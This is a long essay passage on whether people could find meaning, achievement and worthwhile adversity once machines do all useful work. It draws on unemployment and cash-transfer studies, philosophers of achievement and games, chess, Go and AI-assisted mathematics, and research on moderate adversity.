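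He doubts that people with more free time would automatically return to family and community. Preindustrial villagers had close ties partly because they rarely moved away and needed their relatives, and those ties could be oppressive. He offers Sweden as a warning. It has a generous welfare state and very high life satisfaction, but unusually many Swedes live alone, and there is evidence that younger adults there find less meaning in life than older ones. Evidence from one country can't show that comfort caused any of this, and some Swedes may like living alone.

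Frey relies on international data that the economist Betsey Stevenson presents in *What Is There to Fear in a Post AGI World*. People in richer countries report much higher life satisfaction, with a correlation of about 0.8 between satisfaction and the logarithm of income per person. But in a Gallup survey of 132 countries, people in poor countries were more likely to say their lives had an important purpose or meaning. The psychologists Shigehiro Oishi and Ed Diener found that this difference disappeared once they accounted for how religious people were. The data therefore show that wealth does little to provide meaning, but not that it destroys it.

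Japanese survey data show a similar pattern. Since 2024 the government has asked people to rate their sense of *ikigai*, roughly "what makes life worth living", from 0 to 10. People with higher incomes report slightly more of it, but volunteering and taking part in community life are much more strongly associated with it. This is good news if volunteering gives people a purpose, but people who already have one may volunteer more.

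### Unemployment in Marienthal

The classic evidence that people need work for more than money comes from Marienthal, an Austrian village that lost its textile mill at the start of the Great Depression. Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel published their study of the village in 1933. It had about 1,500 inhabitants, and roughly three quarters of its families lived on unemployment benefit. The researchers kept a file on every family, collected records of how people spent their days and secretly timed them walking down the main street.

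The villagers had far more free time but did less with it. They borrowed about half as many library books in 1931 as in 1929, although the library had stopped charging a fee. About two thirds of the men stopped at least twice while walking down the street, compared with about one in six women. Many of the women had lost jobs at the mill too, but they still had meals to cook and children to look after. The researchers classed about 70% of families as resigned and just under a quarter as unbroken.

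Almost everyone in Marienthal was out of work, and not having to watch neighbours leave for the factory each morning evidently didn't protect the villagers from apathy. But they were also very poor, and their mood varied with their income. Families that the researchers described as unbroken had an average of 34 schillings a month per adult, while apathetic families had 19. They had also planned their lives around jobs that suddenly vanished. The villagers may have suffered from poverty and shock as much as from having nothing to do.

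Later evidence on job loss often has the same problem. Marinescu cites Daniel Sullivan and Till von Wachter's finding that losing a job raised the risk of death as a sign that people suffer without work. But the men in their study, long-serving workers in Pennsylvania, also lost a large part of their earnings. To find out how much the work itself matters, researchers need to compare people with and without jobs who have the same income.

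### Work against equal cash in a refugee camp

Hussam, Kelley and colleagues (2022), in *The Psychosocial Value of Employment*, ran such a comparison among 745 Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh, where the law bars them from formal jobs. The researchers randomly divided 149 camp blocks into three groups. People in 33 blocks received 50 taka a week, about 60 US cents, for answering a short survey, and people in another 33 received 450 taka for the same survey. In the remaining 83, people could earn an average of 450 taka a week by working about three days, for around two and a half hours a day. Four times a day, they walked through their block and ticked pictures on a worksheet to show what fifteen neighbours were doing. The researchers told the workers that the results would help aid organisations provide better services.

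After eight weeks, the workers scored 0.21 higher on a combined measure of mental and social well-being than people who got only the small fee. Cash without work raised scores by 0.06, which could easily be due to chance. The work reduced the severity of depression by 0.24 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's scores vary. A year of group counselling for Rohingya mothers had reduced it by 0.15. Workers also did better on memory and arithmetic tests, which suggests they weren't just giving the answers they thought their employers wanted.

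The researchers then offered the workers an extra week of work at various wages. About 70% were willing to do it without pay. More than half of all the workers chose unpaid work over a short survey that paid 200 taka, roughly the average participant's savings.

These results strongly support Frey's claim that joblessness can hurt people even when somebody replaces their income. They give less support to his list of what a job provides. Giving some workers a calendar of their working days in advance made no difference to their well-being. People who had been idle for more of the day at the start did not benefit more than others, and meeting neighbours seemed to matter little. The clearest change was in how workers saw their place in the family. Hussam and colleagues asked participants to rank themselves on a scale where the most valuable member of their family was a ten. Men ranked themselves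 higher if they had work and lower if they received only cash, while women ranked themselves higher in both cases.

If the men felt better because they were providing for their families, the result may not carry over to a society of plenty. No family there would need a breadwinner, so a father couldn't fail at being one. The experiment shows that people can suffer when others expect them to work and they can't. Hussam and colleagues warn against applying the numbers elsewhere, because the refugees had fled mass violence and had very few other ways to spend their time.

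### Money without the need to work

Studies of lottery winners can test whether unearned money makes people's lives emptier. For *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being* (2020), Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini surveyed 3,362 Swedish lottery players 5 to 22 years after a draw. They compared people who played in the same lottery under the same conditions, so only chance decided who won more. Each $100,000 won raised life satisfaction by 0.037 standard deviations, or about 0.07 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Effects on happiness and mental health were smaller and could have been due to chance. The gain in life satisfaction showed no sign of fading.

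The money did the Swedish lottery winners a little good, and there is no sign that it harmed them. But most kept working, only modestly less than before, and anyone who got bored could look for a job. In an automated society, people might want to be useful again and find no job. The Swedish results are good evidence against the idea that unearned money corrupts people, but they show little about what happens to people whose work nobody wants.

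The American cash trial discussed earlier points to a similar limit. Vivalt and colleagues compared recipients with a group of 2,000 people who got $50 a month. They found that recipients felt better than this group in the first year, but no better after that. They also found that recipients' other income fell by about $2,000 a year relative to the comparison group, and that recipients used the time they gained mainly for leisure. Eva Vivalt told CBS News that this could be a good result if people value the leisure.

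The gain in well-being may have faded because recipients got used to the money or because they knew it would stop after three years. They probably did not miss being useful, because they worked only slightly less than before. Like the lottery study, the trial can show what extra money does for people in a society that still depends on human work.

### Retirement and stigma

Retired people may be the closest existing match for people in an automated society. Many have a secure income and don't expect to work again, and few people think less of them for it. Ayse Yemiscigil and colleagues (2021) used the ages at which Americans become eligible for pensions to separate the effects of retirement from those of poor health, which makes some people retire early. They found that retirement tended to increase people's sense of purpose. Stevenson notes that this happened among workers with lower incomes.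 Some of them had left jobs they disliked, so their sense of purpose may have grown because they no longer spent their time on that work.

In 2018, however, Maria Fitzpatrick and Timothy Moore found that deaths among American men rise by about 2% at 62, the age when they can first claim a public pension and many stop working. Retirement may endanger some people even if it suits others, perhaps because it changes how much they drink, drive or move about. Both studies also concern people who had worked for decades. A retired teacher can still think of herself as a teacher, and former pupils may greet her in the street, but in an automated society her grandchildren might never have a career to look back on.

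Retirement also helps to show how much of the pain of unemployment comes from stigma. Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb studied Germans who moved from long-term unemployment into retirement. Their satisfaction with life rose, even though their daily lives hardly changed, since they had no job before or after. People who retired from a job showed little change in satisfaction. The unemployed probably became more satisfied because society doesn't expect retired people to work, so they no longer felt that they were failing to meet its expectations. Relief at no longer having to apply for jobs might also explain part of the rise.

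In a British study published in 2003, Andrew Clark found that unemployment hurt people less when more of the people around them were also unemployed. If nobody had a job, people would have little reason to look down on someone for not having one, and nobody would lose friends by being unable to join in talk about work. So much of the unhappiness now measured among unemployed people might disappear. Marinescu warns that this depends on norms changing. She points out that American women became less satisfied with their lives over several decades in which their economic position improved, possibly because people began to expect them to succeed both at work and at home.

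Marienthal shows that reducing stigma may not be enough, but its people were poor. The lottery winners had money but kept their jobs. No study has followed people who had plenty of money, lived among others who also had no work, and expected never to work again.

### Being needed without a job

History gives some reason to think that people can live well without finding meaning in a job. According to Collier, people before industrialisation had little sense that work itself could be dignified or meaningful, and identified themselves by their place in a close social world. Stevenson makes a similar point about women who were excluded from paid work and found meaning in family and community. But those women were raising children and caring for sick relatives, and their families could hardly have managed without them. The women of Marienthal also had households that depended on them. Deep redundancy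 would take away much of this need for people at home, as well as their employment.

The same is true of most of the evidence from today. A retired man who drives his granddaughter to school is useful in a way he wouldn't be if a machine could take her more safely. Bostrom's fifth layer might still give him a reason to go, because she may like walking to the gate with her grandfather. Nobody has yet lived with almost no other kind of reason to do things, so we don't know whether this kind would be enough.

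Frey proposes building "meaning infrastructure", institutions in which people can earn recognition as they once did in unions, churches and professions. Reliable members would get a say in how things ran, and those who taught others would gain status. Governments could help by paying for buildings, but members would have to depend on one another for the rest. A village choir with one bass needs him even if a machine could sing his part perfectly, because the others want to sing with him. Such institutions would have to be small and numerous, since a choir with forty basses would hardly notice if one stayed at home. They would also have to compete for members' evenings with machines that were better company and didn't require anyone to turn up on time.

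## Achievement when a machine could do it better

Being needed and achieving something are different goods. A choir's only bass may be needed, and he may also take pride in having mastered a hard part. Being needed depends on other people, but a woman who finishes a hard crossword alone on a train has achieved something even though nobody needed the answer. Achievement might therefore survive in a society where machines do all the useful work. That depends on what makes an achievement valuable, and philosophers disagree about this.

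### Bradford on effort and competence

The philosopher Gwen Bradford has worked out the most detailed theory of achievement. On her account, an achievement consists of a product and a difficult process that competently causes it. The product may be a separate thing, such as a vaccine, or the activity itself, such as running a marathon. Bradford (2016), writing for the blog series *Featured Philosop-her*, counts baking a soufflé and winning a game of chess as small achievements, and points out that they wouldn't be achievements if they were easy.

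A process is difficult, in her sense, if it takes a lot of effort from the person doing it. Walking across a room is easy for most people but may be an achievement for someone recovering from a stroke. Competence means, roughly, knowing what one is doing. If someone works hard for years on a confused theory and finds a cure by accident, the cure isn't their achievement, because their understanding didn't lead them to it.

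Bradford (2012) argues in *The Value of Achievements* that the worth of the product can't fully explain why achievements are valuable. If two writers produce equally good novels, and one of them had to fight illness and poverty to finish hers, hers seems the greater achievement. Bradford's explanation is that it is good for people to exercise the capacities that make them human, including reason and the will. Achievements exercise the will because they are difficult, and reason because they require competence. She thinks exercising the two together is worth more than exercising them separately, for instance by carrying bricks all morning and doing an easy sudoku after lunch.

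In Bradford's theory, whether something is an achievement doesn't depend on what anyone else could do. A car can cover a marathon's distance in half an hour, but that doesn't lessen a runner's effort or her knowledge of how to pace herself. So on this view, people could go on achieving things alongside superintelligent machines, as long as they still did difficult things themselves.

The theory has trouble with people who do brilliant work easily. Imagine a poet who writes her best poems in ten minutes and hardly revises. She makes little use of her will, yet most readers would call the poems great achievements. In *The Competition Account of Achievement-Value*, Dunkle instead measures difficulty by how hard others would have to work to compete. Few people could match the poet however hard they tried, so her poems count as achievements.

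But this solution makes her achievement depend on what machines can do. If "others" includes machines that can write equally good poems in a second, competing with her takes no work, and her achievement shrinks to almost nothing. A defender would have to limit the competition to people. That seems reasonable in sport, where people don't think less of sprinters because horses are faster. It is harder to justify if readers admired the poems because hardly anyone could write such poems.

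### Hurka on difficult but trivial goals

In *Games and the Good* (2006), Hurka and Tasioulas debate why skill at games is worth having. Hurka argues that difficult activities are good in themselves, even if their goal is trivial. He says difficulty depends mainly on complexity, meaning how many smaller goals a person has to reach on the way to a larger one.

Hurka offers a simple way to score achievement. Suppose a plan has a final goal, two intermediate steps towards it, and two small steps towards each of those, seven goals in all. Each goal a person achieves is worth one point, plus one for every other goal she achieved as a means to it. The four small steps are worth 1 each, the two intermediate steps 3 each, and the final goal 7, for a total of 17. Seven unrelated successes would score only 7. Hurka admits the numbers are artificial.

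The same scoring applies when a machine takes over part of a plan. If the machine does one intermediate step and the two small steps beneath it, the person has achieved two small steps worth 1 each, an intermediate step worth 3 and a final goal now worth 4, so her total falls from 17 to 9. If she only states the goal and the machine does the rest, she scores 1 at most.

Hurka thinks the goal matters too. If freeing a nation from oppression and winning a major chess tournament are equally hard, he thinks the liberation is still better in itself as well as more useful, because an activity gains value when it succeeds in bringing about something good. On this view, Nelson Mandela deserves more admiration than Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion.

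It follows that people would lack an important good if machines could meet all their needs. They could follow every procedure in farming or medicine, but nobody would eat or recover because they did. Hurka adds that their world could still be better on balance than ours. Few patients, after all, would want to stay ill to give a doctor a fuller life.

### Suits's utopia of games

Hurka's argument builds on *The Grasshopper* (1978), in which the philosopher Bernard Suits retold Aesop's fable with the idle grasshopper as its hero. Suits defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". His longer definition has three parts:

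- **A prelusory goal.** Every game has a goal that one can describe without mentioning the game, such as getting a ball into a hole or standing on a summit.
- **Constitutive rules.** These forbid the most efficient ways of reaching the goal. A golfer may not carry the ball to the hole, and a mountaineer may not take a helicopter.
- **A lusory attitude.** Players accept the rules because the rules make the game possible. A farmer who harvests by hand because he can't afford a machine also uses an inefficient method, but he isn't playing, since he would buy a harvester tomorrow if he could.

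Even a game as easy as rock, paper, scissors fits this definition, which is why Hurka defends the value only of good games. But a machine can't make a game's obstacles obsolete by offering an easier way to the goal, because players have already agreed to ignore easier ways. The goals that Bostrom calls artificial purposes work the same way.

Late in the book, the Grasshopper imagines a utopia where people can meet every need by pressing a telepathic button. They soon tire of lounging on beaches. One man starts building houses by carpentry because it takes skill, although he could order a house by thought. His carpentry is a game because he has chosen an inefficient method for its own sake. For the same reason, research is a game for a scientist who refuses to look up the answer. The Grasshopper concludes that playing games would be the only thing left to do, and so must be the ideal of existence.

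Then he has doubts. Mitchell's *Reconsidering The Grasshopper* describes a final vision in which the people of utopia come to feel that if their lives are merely games, they are "scarcely worth living". They persuade themselves that handmade houses are better than the ones computers make, and they pass laws against the computers' houses. Eventually everyone believes that carpentry and science are vital work. The alternative is worse in a dream the Grasshopper recounts early in the book, where everyone alive is playing a game without knowing it and each person ceases to exist on finding out.

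Research Outreach (2020) calls this a choice between oblivion and delusion, and reports a way out proposed by the philosopher Deborah Vossen. She thinks utopians could invent magnificent games that absorb players in the way athletes call being in the zone. That might make the players happy, but the people in the Grasshopper's vision want their work to matter, and they don't complain that their games are dull.

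### What games leave out

Suits's claim that only games would be left is too strong. Talking with a friend or listening to a quartet is worth doing for its own sake, and neither is an attempt to overcome an obstacle. Many games also need human opponents, whose time would still be scarce.

It is also unclear how much achievement games provide. In his reply to Hurka, John Tasioulas argues that play, rather than achievement, is the main good in games. *Games and the Good Life*, a later paper, defends a view that includes both. If Tasioulas is right, utopians could enjoy the main good in games all day, but a retired surgeon who took up bridge would get a different good from the achievement she had lost.

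Avery Kolers defends games against Hurka in *The Grasshopper's Error* (2015). He argues that the best life is itself played as a game, with roles to fill and smaller games inside it. This may describe a good teacher's life well, but her role depends on having pupils who would learn less without her.

Another worry is that people can't earn more admiration just by making a task harder. A man who hops to the post office has overcome an unnecessary obstacle, but few people would call hopping there a greater achievement than walking. Good games avoid this problem because their designers choose obstacles that reward skill. The Grasshopper says that the lines on a playing field aren't really arbitrary, because where they lie affects how good the game is.

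Astral Codex Ten doubts that sport would stay interesting if science fully explained it. Suppose a computer could predict from a weightlifter's genes and training exactly how much she would lift in two years. The few people with the best genes would compete to follow the perfect programme, and one might lose because he missed a session for his mother's funeral. Engineered bodies would make this worse, since the winner might be whoever could afford the best one. A perfect forecast would ruin the suspense for spectators, but the lifter would still have to do the training, and on Bradford's theory her lift would still be an achievement.

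Hurka's own objection is harder to answer. However difficult players make a game, they can't make its goal matter as much as a patient's recovery. Games could therefore replace the part of achievement that comes from difficulty, but not the part that comes from doing useful work.

### The achievement gap

Machines can also leave people unable to claim much credit for a worthwhile result. In a paper on automation and work, the philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm call this an achievement gap. They present it as the reverse of a responsibility gap, in which a machine does harm and no person seems to be to blame.

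Danaher and Nyholm judge an achievement by weighing four conditions together. The first is the value of the output. When machines take over the central tasks in a workplace, the people who remain often end up maintaining the machines or following their instructions. A warehouse worker who walks a route planned by an algorithm is still useful, but Danaher and Nyholm compare people in these roles to a musician's road crew, who make the concert possible without performing in it.

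To achieve something, a person must also have caused it by something other than luck. A lottery winner bought the ticket but did not achieve her wealth. Machines break the link between person and result in a different way, by doing the decisive work themselves. The programmers of AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, built a system whose moves surprised them. They could claim the program as their achievement, but not its moves. Superintelligent machines could design their own successors, which would weaken even the claim to have achieved the program.

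The third condition is how much effort, time and stress it took the person to produce the result. People usually introduce machines to reduce all three. New burdens may appear elsewhere, as when a driver for a ride-hailing app has to work longer hours to earn a decent wage, but Danaher and Nyholm deny that such burdens make the work a greater achievement.

Finally, it matters whether the person acted voluntarily. Danaher and Nyholm don't think machines make this much less likely, and if nobody had to work, people might act voluntarily more often than they do now.

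The argument has critics. *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered* (Scripter 2024) separates the weak claim that automation may open some gaps from a stronger claim about its overall effect, and rejects the stronger one. Daniel Tigard's *Workplace automation without achievement gaps* accepts that automation threatens achievement but argues that the talk of gaps rests on ambiguities. The critics may be right about the present economy, since new kinds of work have often given people new things to achieve. But machines that outperformed people at practically every task would also outperform them at the new jobs.

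Danaher and Nyholm suggest several remedies, such as letting workers carve their own designs on machine-made furniture, or giving more credit to teams. The carving could be a small but real achievement. Team members who helped bring about a success can share the credit for it, but praise would sound hollow for someone the machines just worked around.

### Four cases compared

When a machine could do what a person is doing, Bradford's conditions and Hurka's concern for the goal suggest checking whether the task is still difficult for her, whether her own competence produces the result, and whether the result is still worth having.

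| Case | Difficulty | Competence | Worth of the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climbing a peak that a helicopter can reach | Unchanged if she climbs | Hers, unless a machine directs each step | Little to begin with, so little to lose |
| Winning at chess | Unchanged against a human opponent | Hers, unless she secretly consults a program | None outside the game |
| Proving a theorem a machine has already proved | Unchanged if she doesn't look at the proof | Hers if she works alone | Mostly gone, though a new proof may add understanding |
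| Curing a disease a machine could cure sooner | Unchanged if she refuses help | Hers if her understanding leads to the cure | Gone, or worse than nothing if patients have to wait |

Climbers lose least when machines can outperform people. Helicopters already fly above many mountains, and people still climb them because they want to climb. Chess is similar, since a checkmate meets no practical need.

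Srinivasa Ramanujan, who taught himself advanced mathematics in southern India with few books, was in a position similar to the mathematician's. G. H. Hardy, who brought him to Cambridge, estimated that about two thirds of Ramanujan's best work in India repeated results others had already found. Hardy admired the mind that could do this but also saw the repetition as a tragic waste. The work was as difficult for Ramanujan as if nobody had done it before, but other mathematicians learned nothing new from it.

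Medical research is the most troubling case. An article on games in the New Statesman (2019) notes that people admire a cure even more if it was hard to find. Suppose a disease kills 1,000 people a year, and a machine could find a cure in a month while a human team would need ten years. If the team insists on working alone, nearly 10,000 people die whom the machine could have saved. If the machine finds the cure first, the team can carry on with its research, but no patient will benefit from it.

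In all four cases, people can preserve the difficulty by refusing help. This may take discipline, since a mathematician who has been stuck for three weeks will know that she could have the answer in a second. On Bradford's theory, though, resisting that temptation is itself an exercise of the will. But refusing help doesn't preserve the worth of what she produces. The achievements that lose the most value are those that would have made a difference to other people, including many that people now admire most.

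### A composer and a Mind

Banks takes up the problem in *Look to Windward* (2000), one of his Culture novels. Ziller, a famous composer, lives on an Orbital run by a Mind. The Mind admits that it could write music that listeners would take for his, and Ziller asks what the point of writing a symphony himself would be. The Mind answers that he would be the one to feel the achievement. When he asks about the audience, it says that listeners would know that one of their own kind, not a Mind, had written the piece.

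The Mind then tells Ziller to think like a mountain climber. Some climbers struggle for days to reach a summit and find others picnicking there who came by aircraft. The climbers could have flown too, if they had only wanted the view. Ziller says he would be annoyed, and the Mind concedes that it is bad manners to land there while people are climbing.

The comparison works if Ziller composes for the sake of composing. It works less well if he wants to give listeners something they would otherwise lack, because climbers don't usually climb for other people's benefit. The Mind's point about the audience helps a little, since only a living composer can give listeners music by a living composer. But its first answer doesn't settle the matter, because Bradford's theory is about actually achieving something, and a person can feel a sense of achievement without having achieved anything.

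### Chess and Go after the machines won

Chess players have lived with superior machines for almost thirty years. In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat Kasparov, then world champion, by 3½ points to 2½. The best programs are now rated about 3,600, while the highest rating any person has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2,882, in 2014. Programs and people are rated in different pools, so the comparison is rough, but a 700-point gap implies that the weaker side would score fewer than two points in a hundred games.

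People kept playing chess after machines surpassed them. Chess.com, the largest chess website, passed 100 million registered members in December 2022, and the 2024 world championship match had a prize fund of $2.5 million. These figures show that an activity can thrive after machines become better at it. They don't show that machines helped chess, because many of those accounts are idle, and the pandemic and the television series *The Queen's Gambit* brought in many players. Programs have their own championships, but far fewer people watch them. Players treat secret help from a program as cheating, so they have in effect added a constitutive rule against a shortcut that didn't exist when Suits wrote.

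The program AlphaGo beat the South Korean Go champion Lee Sedol four games to one in March 2016. Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) later used a strong program to judge 5.8 million moves made by professional players between 1950 and 2021. They found that players made significantly better decisions and tried new moves more often after superhuman programs appeared. Some of the improvement may come from openings that players memorised from the machines. A player who repeats such moves without understanding them shows less competence, in Bradford's sense, than the quality of the moves suggests.

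Lee Sedol retired from professional Go in 2019, after winning 18 international titles. He said that even if he became number one, there was an entity he could not defeat. He had also been in a dispute with the Korean professional association, so the machines may not have been his only reason. His disappointment makes sense if he wanted to be the best at Go, which machines had made permanently impossible. A player who wants to beat her sister, or to play better than she did last year, can still do that.

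Chess and Go were games before the machines arrived, so their survival is better evidence about pastimes like mountaineering than about useful work like medicine. Arithmetic is a closer comparison for useful skills. Observatories and government offices once employed people, known as computers, to calculate by hand. Electronic machines took over that work, and mental calculation survives as a contest. The Mental Calculation World Cup, which began in 2004, usually has only a few dozen competitors.

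### Mathematicians and machine-made proofs

Mathematics is somewhat like a game, since many mathematicians enjoy a problem for its difficulty, but they also want to find out what is true. In January 2026 the AI model GPT-5.2 produced a proof of number 728 on a list of more than a thousand problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Another AI system, Aristotle, put the proof into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Nat Sothanaphan then wrote it up as an ordinary paper so that people could follow the argument.

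The mathematician Terence Tao maintains a public record of what AI systems have contributed to Erdős's problems. It separates proofs that AI found alone from those where people helped or where a solution turned up in older publications. According to the record, the problems vary enormously in difficulty, and some may have stayed open because few people had tried them.

In February 2026 eleven mathematicians, including the Fields medallist Martin Hairer, released First Proof, a test of ten questions from their own research whose answers they had not yet published. OpenAI at first thought six of its model's answers were probably correct, then withdrew one after outside experts examined it. Later in the year, AI systems went on to harder problems.

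These mathematicians were now checking and interpreting work done by machines. Finding a subtle mistake in a long proof takes real competence, and the result is worth having, even if Danaher and Nyholm might call this a supporting role. The role may not last, since programs such as Lean can already check a proof once a person or machine has translated it into formal code.

People may be needed to explain proofs for longer than they are needed to find them. In a 1994 essay, the American mathematician William Thurston argued that mathematicians aim to advance human understanding of mathematics, and that proving theorems is only part of this. If he was right, someone who explains a correct proof that nobody understands has achieved something of value to others. But a superintelligent machine could presumably explain the proof better and adapt the explanation to each reader. A mathematician could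 still work out the proof for herself and understand it deeply, but her colleagues would no longer need her explanation.

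## Whether a good life needs adversity

A mathematician can struggle with a proof for months without being in danger or losing anyone she loves. People could keep that sort of difficulty in a society of plenty by refusing the machines' help. But many people think a good life needs harsher adversity, and that someone who had never suffered would be shallow or unable to cope with their first disappointment. If they are right, machines that cured every disease and prevented every accident would do people some harm as well as good.

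### Effort, risk, hardship and loss

People use "struggle" for at least four different things. Suppose a woman sails alone across an ocean. Hauling in the sails takes effort. She runs a risk of drowning, even if nothing ends up going wrong. Weeks of cold and broken sleep are a hardship that ends when she reaches port. If a snapping cable takes off her hand, she suffers an irreversible loss.

Adversity means hardship, danger or loss that a person has to bear or overcome, so effort alone isn't adversity. Effort, hardship, danger and loss can occur separately. Practising the violin takes effort but puts nobody in danger. A man asleep in a house with a gas leak is in serious danger but comfortable. A week of toothache is a hardship, but the patient may be as well as ever once it stops.

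Effort, hardship and the risk of death are different things, but people often use an argument for one to defend another. A coach who tells a runner that nothing worthwhile comes easily is probably right about effort. If a visitor says the same thing to a child with leukaemia, the visitor is defending hardship and a risk of death, and the runner's experience is no evidence that the child will be better off for them.

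### Hick on building character

The British philosopher of religion John Hick gave the best-known version of the argument that suffering builds character. In *Evil and the God of Love* (1966), he tried to explain why a good God would allow suffering. He argued that God made people immature and put them in a challenging world so that they could become good through their own choices, a process he called soul-making. Hick thought that goodness won by facing temptation and difficulty was worth more than goodness built in by God. He compared God to parents who want their children to grow up honest and brave, and who wouldn't trade that for a childhood of unbroken pleasure.

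Hick then imagined a world in which nobody could get hurt. A climber who fell would float gently to the ground, a murderer's bullets would vanish, and a bank that lost a million dollars to robbers would find another million in the safe. Nobody would therefore need help or have reason to be careful. Hick concluded that people there would have no occasion for courage, generosity or unselfishness.

But in Hick's imaginary world, nothing anyone does has bad consequences. In a society that had only cured cancer and prevented famine, a man could still break a promise to his daughter and have to win back her trust, and a cellist could still learn patience from a hard sonata. Courage does seem to need risk, but the risk could be a broken ankle, or losing a friend by telling her something she doesn't want to hear. Hick's argument is a good reason to keep difficulty and real consequences, but not diseases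 such as childhood leukaemia.

Hick admitted that suffering often crushes people instead of improving them, and that there is far more of it than soul-making seems to need. He replied that people feel compassion most deeply when suffering looks undeserved and useless, and that God could finish soul-making after death. The second reply can't justify a health ministry in withholding a cure, because the ministry can't rely on an afterlife to make up for the harm.

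### Brady on suffering as part of virtue

Michael Brady, a philosopher at the University of Glasgow, defends the value of some suffering without relying on religion. He defines suffering as an unpleasant experience that a person wants to stop. In *Precis of Suffering and Virtue*, a summary of his book, Brady (2021) argues that some suffering is itself part of being virtuous. If a woman betrays a friend, remorse is a fitting response that moves her to repair the damage, and she would be a worse person if she felt nothing. Brady also thinks people need some suffering to develop fortitude, humility, compassion and wisdom, and that suffering can hold groups together, for instance when people show their love by what they endure for one another. He adds that much suffering, such as that caused by the covid pandemic, has no value and that we should relieve it.

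Most of what Brady describes could happen without catastrophes. People in a society of plenty would still betray their friends, so they would still have reasons for remorse. They could still show love by sacrificing time, which stays scarce however much machines produce. His defence of physical pain is more vulnerable, because he argues that pain alerts us to damage better than any feasible alternative would. People born unable to feel pain have to check themselves constantly for cuts and burns, which supports his argument for now. But a machine could do the checking, and engineers who could redesign the nervous system might find a painless warning signal.

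Compassion is a harder case because it requires someone to be suffering. In her review of Brady's *Suffering and Virtue*, Stonestreet suspects that a world that never needed compassion might be better than one that does, but that its inhabitants wouldn't be recognisably human. Brady can accept this, because he claims only that suffering is necessary for "creatures like us".

His view still doesn't give anyone a reason to preserve suffering. It is good to apologise after treading on a stranger's foot, but that is no reason to tread on feet. Compassion can be the best response to a famine, but that doesn't make a famine with compassion better than no famine. There would also be plenty of need for compassion if nobody went hungry, because people would still fall in love with someone who didn't love them back, or train for years and come second.

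### Lives worth telling stories about

In *Serious Stories*, an essay on the website Read the Sequences, Eliezer Yudkowsky notes that writing manuals tell authors to make their characters suffer, and that nearly all the greatest stories are tragedies. He adds that a story in which everything goes right is almost painful to read, and wonders whether living in a world like that would feel the same.

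He sees good reasons to doubt that a good life needs adversity. Most people don't have to escape from assassins, and their lives don't seem emptier for it. A story may need only striving, which an author could test by writing one with plenty of effort and no pain. Readers also want different things from a life than the person living it does, so people can enjoy *Romeo and Juliet* without wanting their own children to die as the lovers do.

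George Orwell, whom Yudkowsky quotes, had a related worry that people can imagine happiness only as relief from effort or pain. Dickens could make a poor family look happy over a roast goose because the reader knew how rarely they ate one. Yudkowsky replies that people who have never felt physical pain don't seem to find ordinary pleasures intolerably weak. But these people have known other kinds of unhappiness, so their experience can't show what a life without any contrast would be like.

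In 1991 the American philosopher J. David Velleman made the argument from stories more carefully. He compared two people who each have ten miserable years of marriage and then many happy ones. One divorces and finds a better partner, while the other stays, and the couple's early troubles teach them how to live together. Velleman thought the second life went better, even if both contained the same amount of happiness, because its bad years had helped bring about the good ones. But his example compares two ways of dealing with ten bad years, and it doesn't show that a couple who were happy from the start would have been better off with a decade of misery.

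Yudkowsky prefers what he calls the "path of courage". People would get rid of the kinds of pain that destroy a mind, and would make themselves stronger so that the remaining pain was less frightening. Their world would have "broken legs, or even broken hearts, but no broken people". He also considers the philosopher David Pearce's proposal to use biotechnology to replace all suffering with different degrees of bliss. Yudkowsky admits that he may prefer the path of courage only because it is the smaller change. Children who grew up without cancer or slavery might think heartbreak was the obvious next thing to abolish.

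Rudolf and Hinder, who wrote a hopeful essay about AI in 2024, accept that adversity is one of the greatest sources of meaning. Their examples are the soldiers who landed in Normandy on D-Day and a poor parent working three jobs to support four children. They argue that adversity can still be meaningful with less suffering and loss. They concede that a good future would be shallower in a sense, but they think this would be good.

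This seems right about the examples. The soldiers' courage meant so much because millions of people were living under Nazi rule. The soldiers were trying to end that rule, not to give their grandchildren a similar chance to be brave. The parent presumably wants her children to have easier lives than hers. Ending an evil leaves later generations less to fight against, but it would be strange to treat that as a reason not to end it. Rudolf and Hinder don't say how much depth would be too much to lose, though, and somebody who cares more about a significant life than a pleasant one might accept less of a loss than they would.

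### Evidence on moderate adversity

These arguments partly depend on how hardship affects people. Defenders of adversity most often cite a study by Seery, Holman and Silver, *Whatever Does Not Kill Us* (2010). The researchers asked 2,398 American adults which of 37 kinds of bad event they had ever experienced, including assaults, divorces, floods and deaths in the family. They then surveyed the same people several times up to 2004 about their distress, their satisfaction with life, how much health problems limited them, and their symptoms of stress over the attacks of 11 September 2001.

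People who had been through a great deal did worst, but the 194 people who reported no bad events also did worse than those who reported a few. The best results tended to come from people with two to four. People with some past adversity also seemed to suffer less when something new went wrong. The pattern held after the researchers allowed for age, income, health and personality.

Seery and colleagues say that their data can't establish causes. People with no bad events had lower scores for conscientiousness and emotional stability than those with two to four. The researchers think a little adversity may have made the others steadier, but steadier people may have better lives anyway. It is also rather unusual to reach 44, the average age in the group with no events, without a single bereavement or serious illness in the family, so some members of this group may have forgotten or left out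 some events.

Even if the pattern is causal, it gives little support to the view that rich countries have become too comfortable. The typical person in the study had been through seven bad events, and 69% had been through at least five. By the study's results, most Americans had already had more adversity than the amount that went with the best outcomes.

Later studies agree that heavy adversity does harm but disagree about whether a little helps. Seery and other colleagues found a similar curve in the laboratory, where people with a moderate number of past troubles coped best with tasks such as keeping a hand in icy water. *Steeling or Sensitizing?*, a study of older adults, found that those who had been through more troubles reacted less to the next one, though each new event still made them more depressed. By contrast, *Sensitization or inoculation* found no sign that moderate adversity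 early in life protected people against later stress in either of its two large samples. *The association between cumulative distal and proximal adversity with depression and anxiety* studied 1,275 Chinese civil servants and found average depression scores of 3.8 for people with no adversities, 3.2 for those with one and 17.0 for those with seven or more. The small dip at one could easily be due to chance. *Interactions of the CSF3R polymorphism and early stress on future orientation* reviews earlier work and concludes that the curve has mostly held up, but these mixed results make that conclusion seem too strong.

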